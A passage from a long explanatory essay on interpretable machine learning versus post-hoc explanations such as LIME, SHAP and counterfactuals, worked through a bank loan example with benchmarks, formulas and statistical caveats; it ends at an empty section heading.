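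The inference fails when there is little noise and the outcome depends on the features in a complicated way. Few models will then do well, and they may all be complicated. It also fails when the available simple models can't come close to the complicated ones, as when the effect of each feature depends on several others. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes clear that "about equally well" depends on a margin somebody has to choose. For a bank with 100,000 applicants, a margin of one percentage point could mean 1,000 more wrong predictions. Even when a simple model that does well exists, people may not find it.

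Rudin and colleagues strengthen the original argument by pointing out that an opaque model, once fitted, always gives the same output for the same applicant, so imitating it is a problem without noise. A simple imitation will usually lose some fidelity, even where a simple model fitted directly to the loan records would have been as accurate as the opaque one. The bank may therefore find it easier to predict repayment with a short formula than to explain its neural network with one.

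### Does accuracy suffer?

In 2018, Rudin compared the three-rule list with COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The two had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions, both for people who were arrested again and for people who weren't. But this is limited evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, because experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy by using a secret model instead of a public one, but not how a short list would do against the best model that a computer could learn from the same records.

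Lending offers a better test. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), wrote to Breiman in 2001 that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for tables of data with noisy outcomes. The FICO results fit her view.

Benchmarks that cover many tables are less favourable. The most useful is TabArena, which ranks methods on 51 datasets. Its makers selected them from 1,053 to represent real-world data, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). The datasets have 748 to 150,000 rows and cover ten domains, including finance and healthcare (*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). Methods receive Elo ratings, as chess players do. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a method rated 400 points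 above another should win about 91 per cent of their comparisons (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026).

When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, a neural network and boosted trees were nearly tied at the top of its main ranking. Foundation models for tables have since overtaken both. Most of these models are trained on huge numbers of artificial tables before they are given any real ones. The bank would then give the model its records of past borrowers along with the new applicant's details. The model would predict repayment without being fitted to those records, so there wouldn't even be a formula specific to the bank to read.

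*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks 99 methods, including additive and linear models. In the selection below, classification means predicting a category, such as default or no default, and regression means predicting a quantity. A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons with all other methods that it won.

| Model | Kind | Elo, all 51 datasets | Win rate | Elo, classification (38) | Elo, regression (13) |
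|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 95% | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 92% | 1,845 | 2,144 |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,368 | 57% | 1,375 | 1,451 |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Additive model | 1,220 | 41% | 1,268 | 1,105 |
| Linear model, tuned | Linear model | 949 | 17% | 1,027 | 397 |

In classification, the additive model trails boosted trees by a modest 107 points, so the boosted trees should win about 65 per cent of the time. But the additive model should lose to Kumo-Tabular about 98 per cent of the time. In regression, it does badly even against boosted trees, and the linear model is barely competitive.

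These ratings record which method wins but not by how much, so a method could win every time by a tenth of a percentage point. The gaps vary widely. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and counts every category equally. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, which uses boosted trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476, a decision tree 0.844, and XGBoost 0.942. A neural network that the paper classes as fully interpretable came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets.

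Foundation models now win more than nine comparisons in ten on tables that include finance and healthcare. That makes it hard to maintain Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems, and could not. But where outcomes are very noisy, as with loan defaults or rearrests, a good additive model may lose too little accuracy to matter. TabArena's overall ratings can't confirm this, because they don't separate noisy tables from the rest. A bank can check by fitting both kinds of model to its own records.

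Rudin also replies that benchmarks hold the data fixed, so they miss any gain from improving it. In a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. But power engineers could read the logistic regressions, and their comments exposed faults in the data. Correcting these faults improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. However, a team could use a readable model to clean its data and then deploy an opaque one.

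Opaque models may also help create readable ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that takes a table and outputs the curves of an additive model. People could read the curves without understanding the network that produced them.

### Images and text

A photograph is made up of pixels rather than features like income, and a rule about a single pixel would mean nothing. There is also little noise, because the same picture always shows the same object. Photographs therefore lack both conditions for expecting a simple model, and Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate work on images and language.

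For images, Rudin proposes building some of the reasoning that people use into the network. One design adds a final layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. The network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. It adds up the weighted similarities to make the prediction. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they came from. The comparisons produce the output, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. But the earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, remain an ordinary deep network, so the model is only partly interpretable.

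Even that much may not be possible for large models that handle text. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu point out in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that an equally good simple model can be very hard to find and in some cases may not exist. Rudin and colleagues themselves allow exceptions, including cases where building an interpretable model isn't practical.

### How readable, to whom, and is it fair?

Lipton's objection to very long formulas also applies to additive models with hundreds of curves. Allowing pairs of features makes this worse, since the FICO data's 23 features form 253 pairs. Rudin answers by demanding models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, which designers get by penalizing size. This is a good answer for the 11-feature credit model, but it weakens the appeal to benchmarks. Explainable boosting machines need not be sparse, so their ratings are weak evidence of how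 well index-card models would do on the same tables. A large model can still give short explanations of single cases. In a balanced decision tree with 200 end points, an applicant's case passes through only seven or eight questions. That would help the applicant, but a regulator who wanted to check the whole tree would still have to read 200 paths.

A model can also be readable and still unjust. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fair rule for allocating donor organs, except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Understanding this rule would make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues conclude that understanding isn't enough for trust. The example also shows why Rudin wants readable models, because anyone who read the rule would object to the clause about cars, which might go unnoticed in an opaque model. Readers can question the three-rule list in the same way, since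 its first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record.

Some injustice is harder to see because, as Leblanc notes, innocent-looking features can together carry information about sex or ethnic origin. Reading the model shows exactly how it uses those features, but only statistics on outcomes for each group can show whether the results are fair. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a readable additive model suited to credit screening, warns that its rules may reflect bias or errors in measurement. The Rashomon effect offers some help, because algorithms can now list all the good models of certain simple kinds. A regulator could use such a list to check a bank's claim that no fairer model is equally accurate.

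The remaining objection is that a model a statistician can read may still be opaque to the person it affects. The refused applicant could add up points on a scoring sheet but would struggle with curves on a log-odds scale, and even specialists misread coefficients. People who can follow a model may still miss its errors. The best reply is that an expert can read the model for the applicant. An ombudsman's statistician, or one of the free experts Vredenburgh proposes, can check the bank's account of an interpretable model against the model itself. With a post-hoc explanation, the expert would first have to establish that the explanation was true.

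None of this helps if the bank keeps its scoring sheet secret, and companies that charge for each prediction have good reason to do so. Rudin therefore suggests a legal rule: for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A bank whose foundation model was slightly more accurate could escape this rule by saying that no interpretable model matches it. Rudin's weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones were. The bank would then have to disclose the gap, and a regulator could ask whether half a percentage point justifies a model that nobody can follow. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to make organisations try the simple methods properly. But a bank that prefers its opaque model benefits if the interpretable one does badly, so the regulator would need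 the data to repeat the test.

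## The case for explaining opaque models afterwards

Even under Rudin's proposed rule, a bank could keep an opaque model that predicted better than any interpretable one. Supporters of post-hoc explanation agree with allowing this. They would let the bank meet the explainability requirement by using a second method to explain each decision. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler approximation that people can understand. The bank keeps its more accurate predictions, and the applicant still learns something about the refusal. The same approach works for images and text.

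The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which give each feature a share of the prediction. In their general forms, they need only the model's outputs on chosen inputs, so they work on almost any model. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed the output.

Suppose the bank has replaced its formula with several hundred decision trees. The refused applicant still has an income of 30,000 euros and a debt ratio of 25 per cent, and the new model puts their probability of repayment at 0.20. The bank still lends at 0.5 or above.

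### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that a complicated function often looks roughly straight if you examine a small enough piece of it. LIME makes many altered copies of the application and runs the bank's model on each. It gives every copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, fits a simple formula to the weighted results, and reports the coefficients. The formula is the one with the lowest value of

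sum over all copies of [weight × (model's output − formula's output)²] + penalty for complexity

The weight is e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real application and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. In the example below, σ is 1, and a change of 10,000 euros or 5 points in the debt ratio counts as a distance of 1.

| Application | Model's output | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
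| 30,000 euros, 25% (the real one) | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 33,000 euros, 25% | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.91 |
| 30,000 euros, 22% | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 60,000 euros, 10% | 0.93 | 4.2 | almost 0 |

The fitted formula adds 0.02 for each extra 1,000 euros of income and subtracts 0.03 for each extra point of debt ratio. It matches the first three rows exactly. It would give the last row a probability of 1.25, which is impossible, but that row has almost no weight. Real uses of LIME involve thousands of copies, and the fit is rarely exact.

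The formula describes small changes, so the applicant would be wrong to infer from these coefficients that another 15,000 euros of income would raise the probability to 0.5. A copy with 15,000 euros more would have a weight of only about 0.11. Mittelstadt notes that local approximations trade off how much they reveal, how simple they are and how many cases they cover. He also argues that the fitted formula is a tool for deriving explanatory statements, not an explanation itself. One such statement is that a slightly lower debt ratio would have raised this applicant's score.

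The penalty keeps explanations short when a model has many features. Ribeiro and colleagues limited how many words of a text, or patches of an image, an explanation could include. They also admit that the method cannot explain some behaviour. If a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", for example, no list of patches can show why, because the whole image is sepia. And if the model is very irregular even close to the applicant, no straight-line formula will fit. LIME can measure how well its formula fits, so the bank could report that figure with the coefficients.

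One of their experiments shows why a developer might want such a tool. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of posts it had not seen. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On websites about the same subjects, it was right only 57 per cent of the time. The researchers then removed many of the misleading words and trained a second version, which did worse on the posts (89 per cent) but better on the websites (69 per cent). Anyone choosing by accuracy on the posts would have picked the worse version. People recruited online, who had no training in machine learning, were good at picking the better version when they saw explanations from both.

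In another experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look may account for some of the change. Anybody could also have recognised this flaw once LIME had highlighted it. In both experiments, explanations helped people find a model's faults, which is a different use from telling an applicant why the bank refused a loan.

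### SHAP

SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a taxi ride. Alice would pay 10 dollars alone, Bob would pay 15 because he has a worse passenger rating, and together they pay 20. If Alice books first, she adds 10 dollars to the fare, and if she joins Bob, she adds 5. Her fair share is the average, 7.50 dollars, which leaves 12.50 for Bob.

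In SHAP, the features correspond to the passengers and the model's output to the fare. Suppose the bank's model has an average output of 0.60 over all applicants. If you know only this applicant's income, the average becomes 0.40. If you know only the debt ratio, it becomes 0.50. If you know both, you have the actual output, 0.20. SHAP divides the gap of −0.40 between the two features, but how much each one contributes depends on which you learn first.

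| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 to 0.40, or −0.20 | 0.40 to 0.20, or −0.20 |
| Debt ratio first | 0.50 to 0.20, or −0.30 | 0.60 to 0.50, or −0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The two shares add up to the gap. For any number of features, the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and *i*) − v(S) ]

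Here M is the number of features, S runs through every set of features without *i* (including the empty set), |S| is its size, and v(S) is the average output when you know only the features in S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features this fraction is always ½, so income's share is ½ × (0.40 − 0.60) + ½ × (0.20 − 0.50) = −0.25.

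Lundberg and Lee chose this formula because no other way of giving features additive shares has all three of the following properties.

- Local accuracy: the shares and the average output add up to the model's output for this applicant.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets a share of zero.
- Consistency: if the bank changes its model so that a feature adds at least as much to the output as before, whatever else is known, the feature's share does not fall.

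The proof builds on a 1985 result in game theory. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME, with its usual weights, violates local accuracy, consistency or both, and that a different set of weights makes LIME's regression produce SHAP values.

The formula is unique only once someone decides what it means to know one feature and not the others. Most models can't run with the debt ratio missing, so SHAP fills the gap with other people's debt ratios and averages the outputs. Those ratios could come from people who also earn 30,000 euros or from all applicants. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP the first way but allow software to use the second as a shortcut, which treats the features as independent. If low earners tend to have more debt, the two choices give different shares and measure different things. Software also needs shortcuts because the number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature.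 The 23 features in FICO's credit data form about 8.4 million sets.

For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the average applicant earns 40,000 euros and has a debt ratio of 20 per cent, then under the bank's original loan formula income's share of the log-odds is 0.05 × (30 − 40) = −0.5, and the debt ratio's is −0.10 × (25 − 20) = −0.5. SHAP therefore gives the two features equal shares, although the formula's own terms for this applicant were +1.5 for income and −2.5 for debt. Both accounts are correct, but SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, whereas the formula's terms start from an income and a debt ratio of zero. An applicant who receives only the shares could easily miss this difference.

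### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people a statement such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model gave one score because certain features had certain values, and that it would have given another score if those features had had other values and the rest had stayed the same. The best one, in general, changes as little as possible. To find it, a computer searches for the altered application *x′* that solves

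minimise over *x′*, maximise over λ: λ × (f(*x′*) − *y′*)² + d(*x*, *x′*)

where *x* is the real application, f is the model and *y′* is the output the applicant wanted. The first term penalises an altered application that misses the target, and d measures how far it is from the real one. In practice, the computer keeps raising λ and solving again until the output is close enough to *y′*.

The original loan formula is simple enough for a person to do this by hand. The applicant scored −0.5 and needed 0 to get the loan. Another 10,000 euros of income would have added the missing 0.5, and so would a debt ratio 5 points lower, because each point takes 0.10 off the score.

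Which of them is smaller depends on how you compare euros with percentage points. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of people's values from the median, and then adding up the results. If that distance is 8,000 euros for income and 5 points for the debt ratio, the change in income measures 1.25, the change in debt measures 1, and half of each measures 1.125. The search therefore picks the change in debt alone. This measure tends to favour changes to only a few features, which makes the result easier to communicate. But if debt ratios typically lay only 3 points from the median, the change in debt would measure 1.67 and the search would pick income.

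A badly chosen measure can produce nonsensical results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Their first measure ignored how widely each feature varied, and it produced an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student. The measure described above gave sensible results. For example, the network would have predicted an average grade for one black student if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

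Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different result from the same model. The law student's counterfactual serves the first two aims, because it shows that the network's prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. In the loan case, telling the applicant that a debt ratio of 20 per cent would have been enough identifies a figure they could check for mistakes or try to reduce. It does not show that the bank was right to set the threshold there.

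A single counterfactual may be no use for some of these aims. The applicant may be unable to make the nearest change but able to make a more distant one, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals. They also treat the features as independent, although someone who works longer hours to earn more might well pay off debts too. They defend this partly because a clerical error in one figure usually leaves the others unchanged. The assumption therefore suits people checking their records better than people planning what to change.

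This method also suits the bank, which can give counterfactuals without publishing the model or explaining how it works. Wachter and colleagues hoped that this would make lenders more willing to explain their decisions. They wanted people to receive counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human had also played a part.

### What people expect from an explanation

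How people explain things to each other gives some support to these methods. Miller reviewed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that everyday explanations are contrastive. When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. Explanations are also selective, in that people pick out one or two causes, often the most unusual, and don't expect a full list.

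A refused applicant who asks "why?" probably means "why didn't you lend to me?", and a counterfactual answers that directly. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) similarly argues that counterfactuals answer a clear question, while it is often unclear what question a feature attribution answers. SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, but the applicant may have a different comparison in mind. For example, someone who asks why a colleague on the same salary got a loan needs a comparison with that colleague.

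Miller's findings also weaken one argument for interpretable models. Even if the bank used a readable formula with 11 features, most applicants would want to hear about only two or three, so somebody would still have to choose which ones to mention. That choice gives the bank some control over what applicants learn. In *SIDEs* (2024), Sullivan warns of "explanation hacking", in which a deployer exploits a method's flexibility to show people only the explanations they will find agreeable. A bank could tell every refused applicant about income and never mention a feature that would start an argument. Even if the explanations were all true and satisfying, they could still make the bank harder to hold to account.

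### Explanation or rationalisation

Critics object that a method which never looks inside the model can only rationalise its output. Babic and colleagues call such methods "fool's gold". They distinguish the reason somebody acted from a reason that would make the act right, and argue that an explanation should give the first. In their view, a post-hoc method shows at most that the decision was reasonable.

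Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that a post-hoc explanation may give people significant understanding of a model even though it computes a different function and its output sometimes differs from the model's. Critics infer from these differences that it probably gives no such understanding. Fleisher rejects that inference because scientists learn a great deal from theories that are false in the same ways.

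One example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules never interacted. The interactions make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature, so the law is roughly accurate in those conditions, and people learn from it that they can ignore the interactions. Some idealisations are much further from the truth. Biologists have used a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. These assumptions remove complications that matter in nature, so that the long-term benefit of sharing is easier to see.

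Fleisher argues that LIME simplifies in the same ways. Its formula is short enough to work out on paper. It treats some features as if they had no effect, which draws attention to the rest. It also leaves out large changes to an application, because applicants mostly want to know about small ones.

This is a good answer to the claim that an approximation can never explain anything, but it doesn't show that a given approximation succeeds. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP often give different results about which features mattered, and that successful uses may be rare at present. Sullivan makes this point with a Dutch example. When the country's health institute modelled nitrogen pollution in 2021, it saved computation by assuming that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution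 to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption. Like the gas law, the assumption was a simplification, but it distorted a factor that affected who was responsible for the pollution.

Sullivan holds that an idealisation of this kind succeeds only if it distorts nothing that made a difference to the result. This suggests testing an explanation by removing the features it treats as irrelevant and checking whether the model's decision stays the same. If the debt ratio is the only feature that matters in a LIME explanation of a refusal, but the model approves the loan when the income figure changes, the explanation has failed. How much failure is tolerable depends on the purpose. A developer looking for bugs may accept the most probable reason for an output, while an applicant wants the actual reason.

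By Fleisher's own account, a bank that tells an applicant they were refused because of low income respects their right to an explanation only if income really was the reason. The bat model is therefore a poor guide for lenders. Biologists who use it know it leaves out the fact that bats reproduce sexually, but an applicant given a list of three features doesn't know what the list leaves out, and that might be what they would have complained about.

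### Checking explanations against evidence

A different defence relies on experiment. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations can be only approximately true and still produce knowledge, provided researchers state the explanations' limits and test what they suggest. Oh calls this "bounded factivity". The main example is a study of pancreatic tissue by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes and used post-hoc methods to see which parts of the tissue mattered to the models' predictions. The results led them to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin and other hormones. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

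The measurements confirmed something about diabetes, and would have done so even if the post-hoc methods had misdescribed the model. That is fine for science, which is all Oh sets out to defend, but it doesn't help the loan applicant. If the bank shows that people with high debt ratios default more often, it has a reason to consider debts, but it hasn't shown that its model refused this applicant because of debts.

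Oh also argues that accepting an interpretable model is much like accepting a post-hoc explanation, since the interpretable model is itself only an approximation of the world. This is true, but errors in the two have different consequences for accountability. An error in the bank's formula is part of how the bank made the decision, and anyone who reads the formula can object to it, whereas an error in a post-hoc explanation hides how the bank decided.

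The comparison with people is more persuasive. Human experts often can't say how they reached a judgement, and the reasons they give afterwards may be reconstructions. If people accept such reasons from doctors and loan officers, it seems inconsistent to reject approximate explanations of models. Oh adds that investigators can examine a model far more thoroughly than a mind. A bank can rerun its model on a thousand variations of a loan application in seconds, while a loan officer can't forget an application and decide it again with a different income.

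An ombudsman with access to the model could check a counterfactual in a single run, by entering the altered figures and seeing whether the model approved the loan. Checking a LIME or SHAP explanation would take more work, because the ombudsman would also need the bank's settings, such as the size of LIME's neighbourhood or the group of people used for SHAP's averages. Different settings could give the features different shares even if both calculations were correct.

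## The case for treating explanations as statistics

Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before anyone tried to explain a neural network. Two regressions on the same data can give a feature different coefficients, and both can be correct because they estimate different quantities. Some researchers now argue that explanations of machine learning models are summaries of the same kind, and that people should interpret them as carefully as regression coefficients.

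### What a coefficient summarises

Suppose the bank sorts its past borrowers into four equal-sized groups and records their total debt in euros instead of their debt ratio.

| Group | Income | Total debt | Share that repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 5,000 | 55% |
| B | 20,000 | 15,000 | 45% |
| C | 40,000 | 15,000 | 75% |
| D | 40,000 | 25,000 | 65% |

If the bank looks only at debt, it finds that people who owed more were more likely to repay. The share that repaid was 55 per cent among those who owed 5,000 euros, 60 per cent on average among those who owed 15,000, and 65 per cent among those who owed 25,000. Debt therefore has a coefficient of +0.5, or half a percentage point for every 1,000 euros. If the bank uses income as well, one formula fits all four groups exactly:

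share that repaid (%) = 30 + 1.5 × income − 1 × debt

with both in thousands of euros. Debt now has a coefficient of −1. The sign changes because people with higher incomes borrow more, so debt on its own partly stands in for income. Income's coefficient changes too, from 1 on its own to 1.5. The first coefficient for debt compares all borrowers who owed different amounts, and the second compares borrowers with the same income. Both are right, but neither means much to a reader who doesn't know what else is in the model.

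As with the original loan formula, the association may also not be causal. Perhaps people repay because they have secure jobs, and secure jobs also pay better. Income would then predict repayment well, but a one-off bonus wouldn't make anyone more likely to repay. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) gives a similar example from economics. If a regression relates health insurance to how often people see a doctor but leaves out how healthy they are, its coefficient mixes the effect of having insurance with the effect of being ill.

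Income causes the model's score in the sense that raising the income figure and rerunning the model produces a higher score. Counterfactual explanations depend on this. But the applicant may easily mistake this fact about the model for a fact about borrowers.

### Models that predict and models that explain

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the larger one, which Breiman put at 98 per cent of the profession, assume that a process of a known form produced the data. They might assume a logistic regression, estimate its coefficients and treat them as information about the process. The rest treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well. The same function can serve either purpose. Fokoué (2025) points out in *No Intelligence Without Statistics* that a logistic regression has the same structure as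 a one-layer neural network.

Breiman complained that people in the first culture drew conclusions about the world that were really about their model. In one study of whether a university underpaid women, a statistician regressed salaries on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman thought they should first have asked whether the data could answer the question.

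The Rashomon effect, which Breiman named in the same paper, makes such conclusions even less reliable. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and usually many of the resulting equations have nearly the same error. In the three examples Breiman gives, only one variable appears in more than one equation, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other.

Breiman's best example uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables for predicting who survived. Logistic regression was wrong for 17.4 per cent of patients, and its coefficients singled out variables 7 and 11. A random forest was wrong for 12.3 per cent. To find which variables the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled each one in turn and measured how much the errors increased. This singled out variables 12 and 17 instead. A forest that used just one of them was wrong for 14.3 per cent, and using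 both was no better because they were highly correlated.

Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the underlying process, so analysts should aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the result. The statistician Bradley Efron replied by asking in what sense any of these variables was "important". That is a good question because the forest could predict almost as well without variable 12 as long as variable 17 was included.

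David Cox, another statistician who replied, objected that people often want predictions about changed conditions, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used 10 per cent fewer X-rays. Without some understanding of the process, such predictions become increasingly tentative. An applicant who asks whether paying off a debt would make them a better borrower is asking for this kind of prediction.

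Shmueli explains why the best model for prediction may differ from the true one. If a model predicts a quantity, its expected squared error on new cases is

noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that no model could predict. Bias is how far the model's average prediction would be from the truth if someone refitted it to many samples, and variance is how much its predictions would differ from sample to sample. Suppose ten features affect how much money the bank loses on a loan. A formula with all ten might have no bias but a variance of 9, because the bank has too few records to estimate ten coefficients well. A formula with three of them might have a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 2. Adding noise of 20 gives expected errors of 29 and 26, so the three-feature formula predicts better even though it omits seven real causes.

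A model built for prediction can also use facts that do not cause the outcome it predicts. Shmueli notes that gaps in a company's financial statements may help to predict fraud. A lending model might likewise give applicants a lower score for leaving a box blank, although filling it in would not make them more likely to repay. An explanation with perfect fidelity would show that the blank box lowered the score, but not why people default.

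### Statistics of a function

A mean reduces a whole distribution of incomes to one number. Bordt and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation reduces a model in the same way. They define a statistic of a function as any rule of the form

F(f, D, x) = a list of numbers

where f is the model, D is a distribution of cases, such as all the bank's applicants, and x is one case. A particular statistic may ignore D or x. This definition covers SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, and also measures that few people would call explanations, such as a model's error rate or how fairly it treats different groups. The table applies four such statistics to the bank's original loan formula. The applicant is the one with an income of 30,000 euros and a debt ratio of 25 per cent, and the approval gap is invented.

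| Statistic | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, without a penalty for complexity | +0.05 for each 1,000 euros of income, −0.10 for each point of debt ratio | How do small changes affect the score? |
| SHAP | −0.5 for income, −0.5 for debt ratio | How can the features share the gap between this score and the average one? |
| Counterfactual explanation | A debt ratio of 20 per cent | What is the nearest application that the bank would approve? |
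| Fairness measure | 8 percentage points | How far apart are the approval rates of two groups? |

Classifying these explanations as statistics does not show that any of them is useful. Bordt and colleagues separate a method's mathematical form from its interpretation. A statistic has an interpretation, they say, if it formalises an intuitive concept and the link between the two is clear. They think much of the research on explanation methods studies only the mathematics, such as how an explanation changes when the model changes slightly.

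Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an informal idea, but Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to argue that it does. One is to show that independent attempts to define the idea are equivalent, as happened with definitions of computability in the 1930s. The other is to list the properties any good definition should have and prove that only one definition has them all.

Counterfactual explanations pass the test because they formalise the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Anchors, which are rules describing a set of similar cases that get the same output, also pass. For the loan formula, one anchor is that the bank refuses anyone who earns 30,000 euros or less and has a debt ratio above 20 per cent. Both methods also have clear limits. The refused applicant's counterfactual doesn't show what anybody else would have to change, and the anchor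 doesn't cover people who earn 50,000.

Bordt and colleagues argue that most feature attribution methods lack a clear interpretation. The methods are all meant to show which features were important to a prediction, but they often give very different answers, so they cannot all be formalising the same concept. This argument is incomplete, because the mean and the median can also differ greatly and both have clear interpretations. Disagreement between methods therefore does not show that each one lacks a clear interpretation. The stronger objection is that it is unclear how the numbers these methods produce relate to importance. An applicant who learns that income's share was −0.25 doesn't know what to conclude.

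Lundberg and Lee proved that only one formula has their three properties, so SHAP's defenders could reply that it passes by the second route. But those properties concern how the shares add up and how they respond to changes in the model, and they don't settle what it means for a feature to be important. The formula also depends on how SHAP fills in missing features. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) notes that Lundberg and colleagues first averaged over all applicants as a shortcut and later came to prefer it. They preferred it because it corresponds to setting a feature to a chosen value and seeing what the model does.

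SHAP values can also hide interactions between features. A model might put the probability of repayment at 0.8 for applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions, owning a home or being self-employed, and at 0.4 for those who meet both or neither. If half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the other, the average output is 0.6. A self-employed homeowner gets 0.4, and SHAP attributes −0.1 to each fact. An employed tenant also gets 0.4, with −0.1 for renting and −0.1 for having an employer. In both cases, the SHAP values don't show that changing just one of the two facts would have doubled the probability.

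Jessica Hullman reports a more general result in a statistics blog post about a 2023 talk by von Luxburg. An extended form of SHAP, which adds terms for combinations of features, can describe a model fully once it covers the largest combination the model uses. When many features interact, a full description needs far more terms than anyone could read.

### Misread numbers

Even statistics with a clear interpretation are easy to misread, and Bordt and colleagues use the p-value as their main example. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis might be, for instance, that a lender treats men and women alike. People often mistake the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

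A lender flagged for discrimination because its p-value is below 0.05 can have much more than a 5 per cent chance of being innocent. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 lenders, of which 100 discriminate, and flags those with a p-value below 0.05. If the test catches 80 of the 100, and also flags 5 per cent of the 900 fair lenders by chance, the regulator flags 125 lenders. Of these, 45 are fair, which is 36 per cent.

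Students spend years learning to avoid such mistakes, and Bordt and colleagues think explanation methods are at least as hard to read. People often wrongly assume that a feature with a share of zero made no difference. Under the loan formula, an applicant who earns exactly the average of 40,000 euros gets a SHAP share of zero for income. If this applicant's debt ratio is 20 per cent, the bank approves the loan, but it would refuse if their income fell to 25,000 euros. Other people wrongly conclude that a model is fair because sex or ethnic origin has a share of zero, or that a feature with a large share causes the outcome in the real world.

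### What a requirement could ask for

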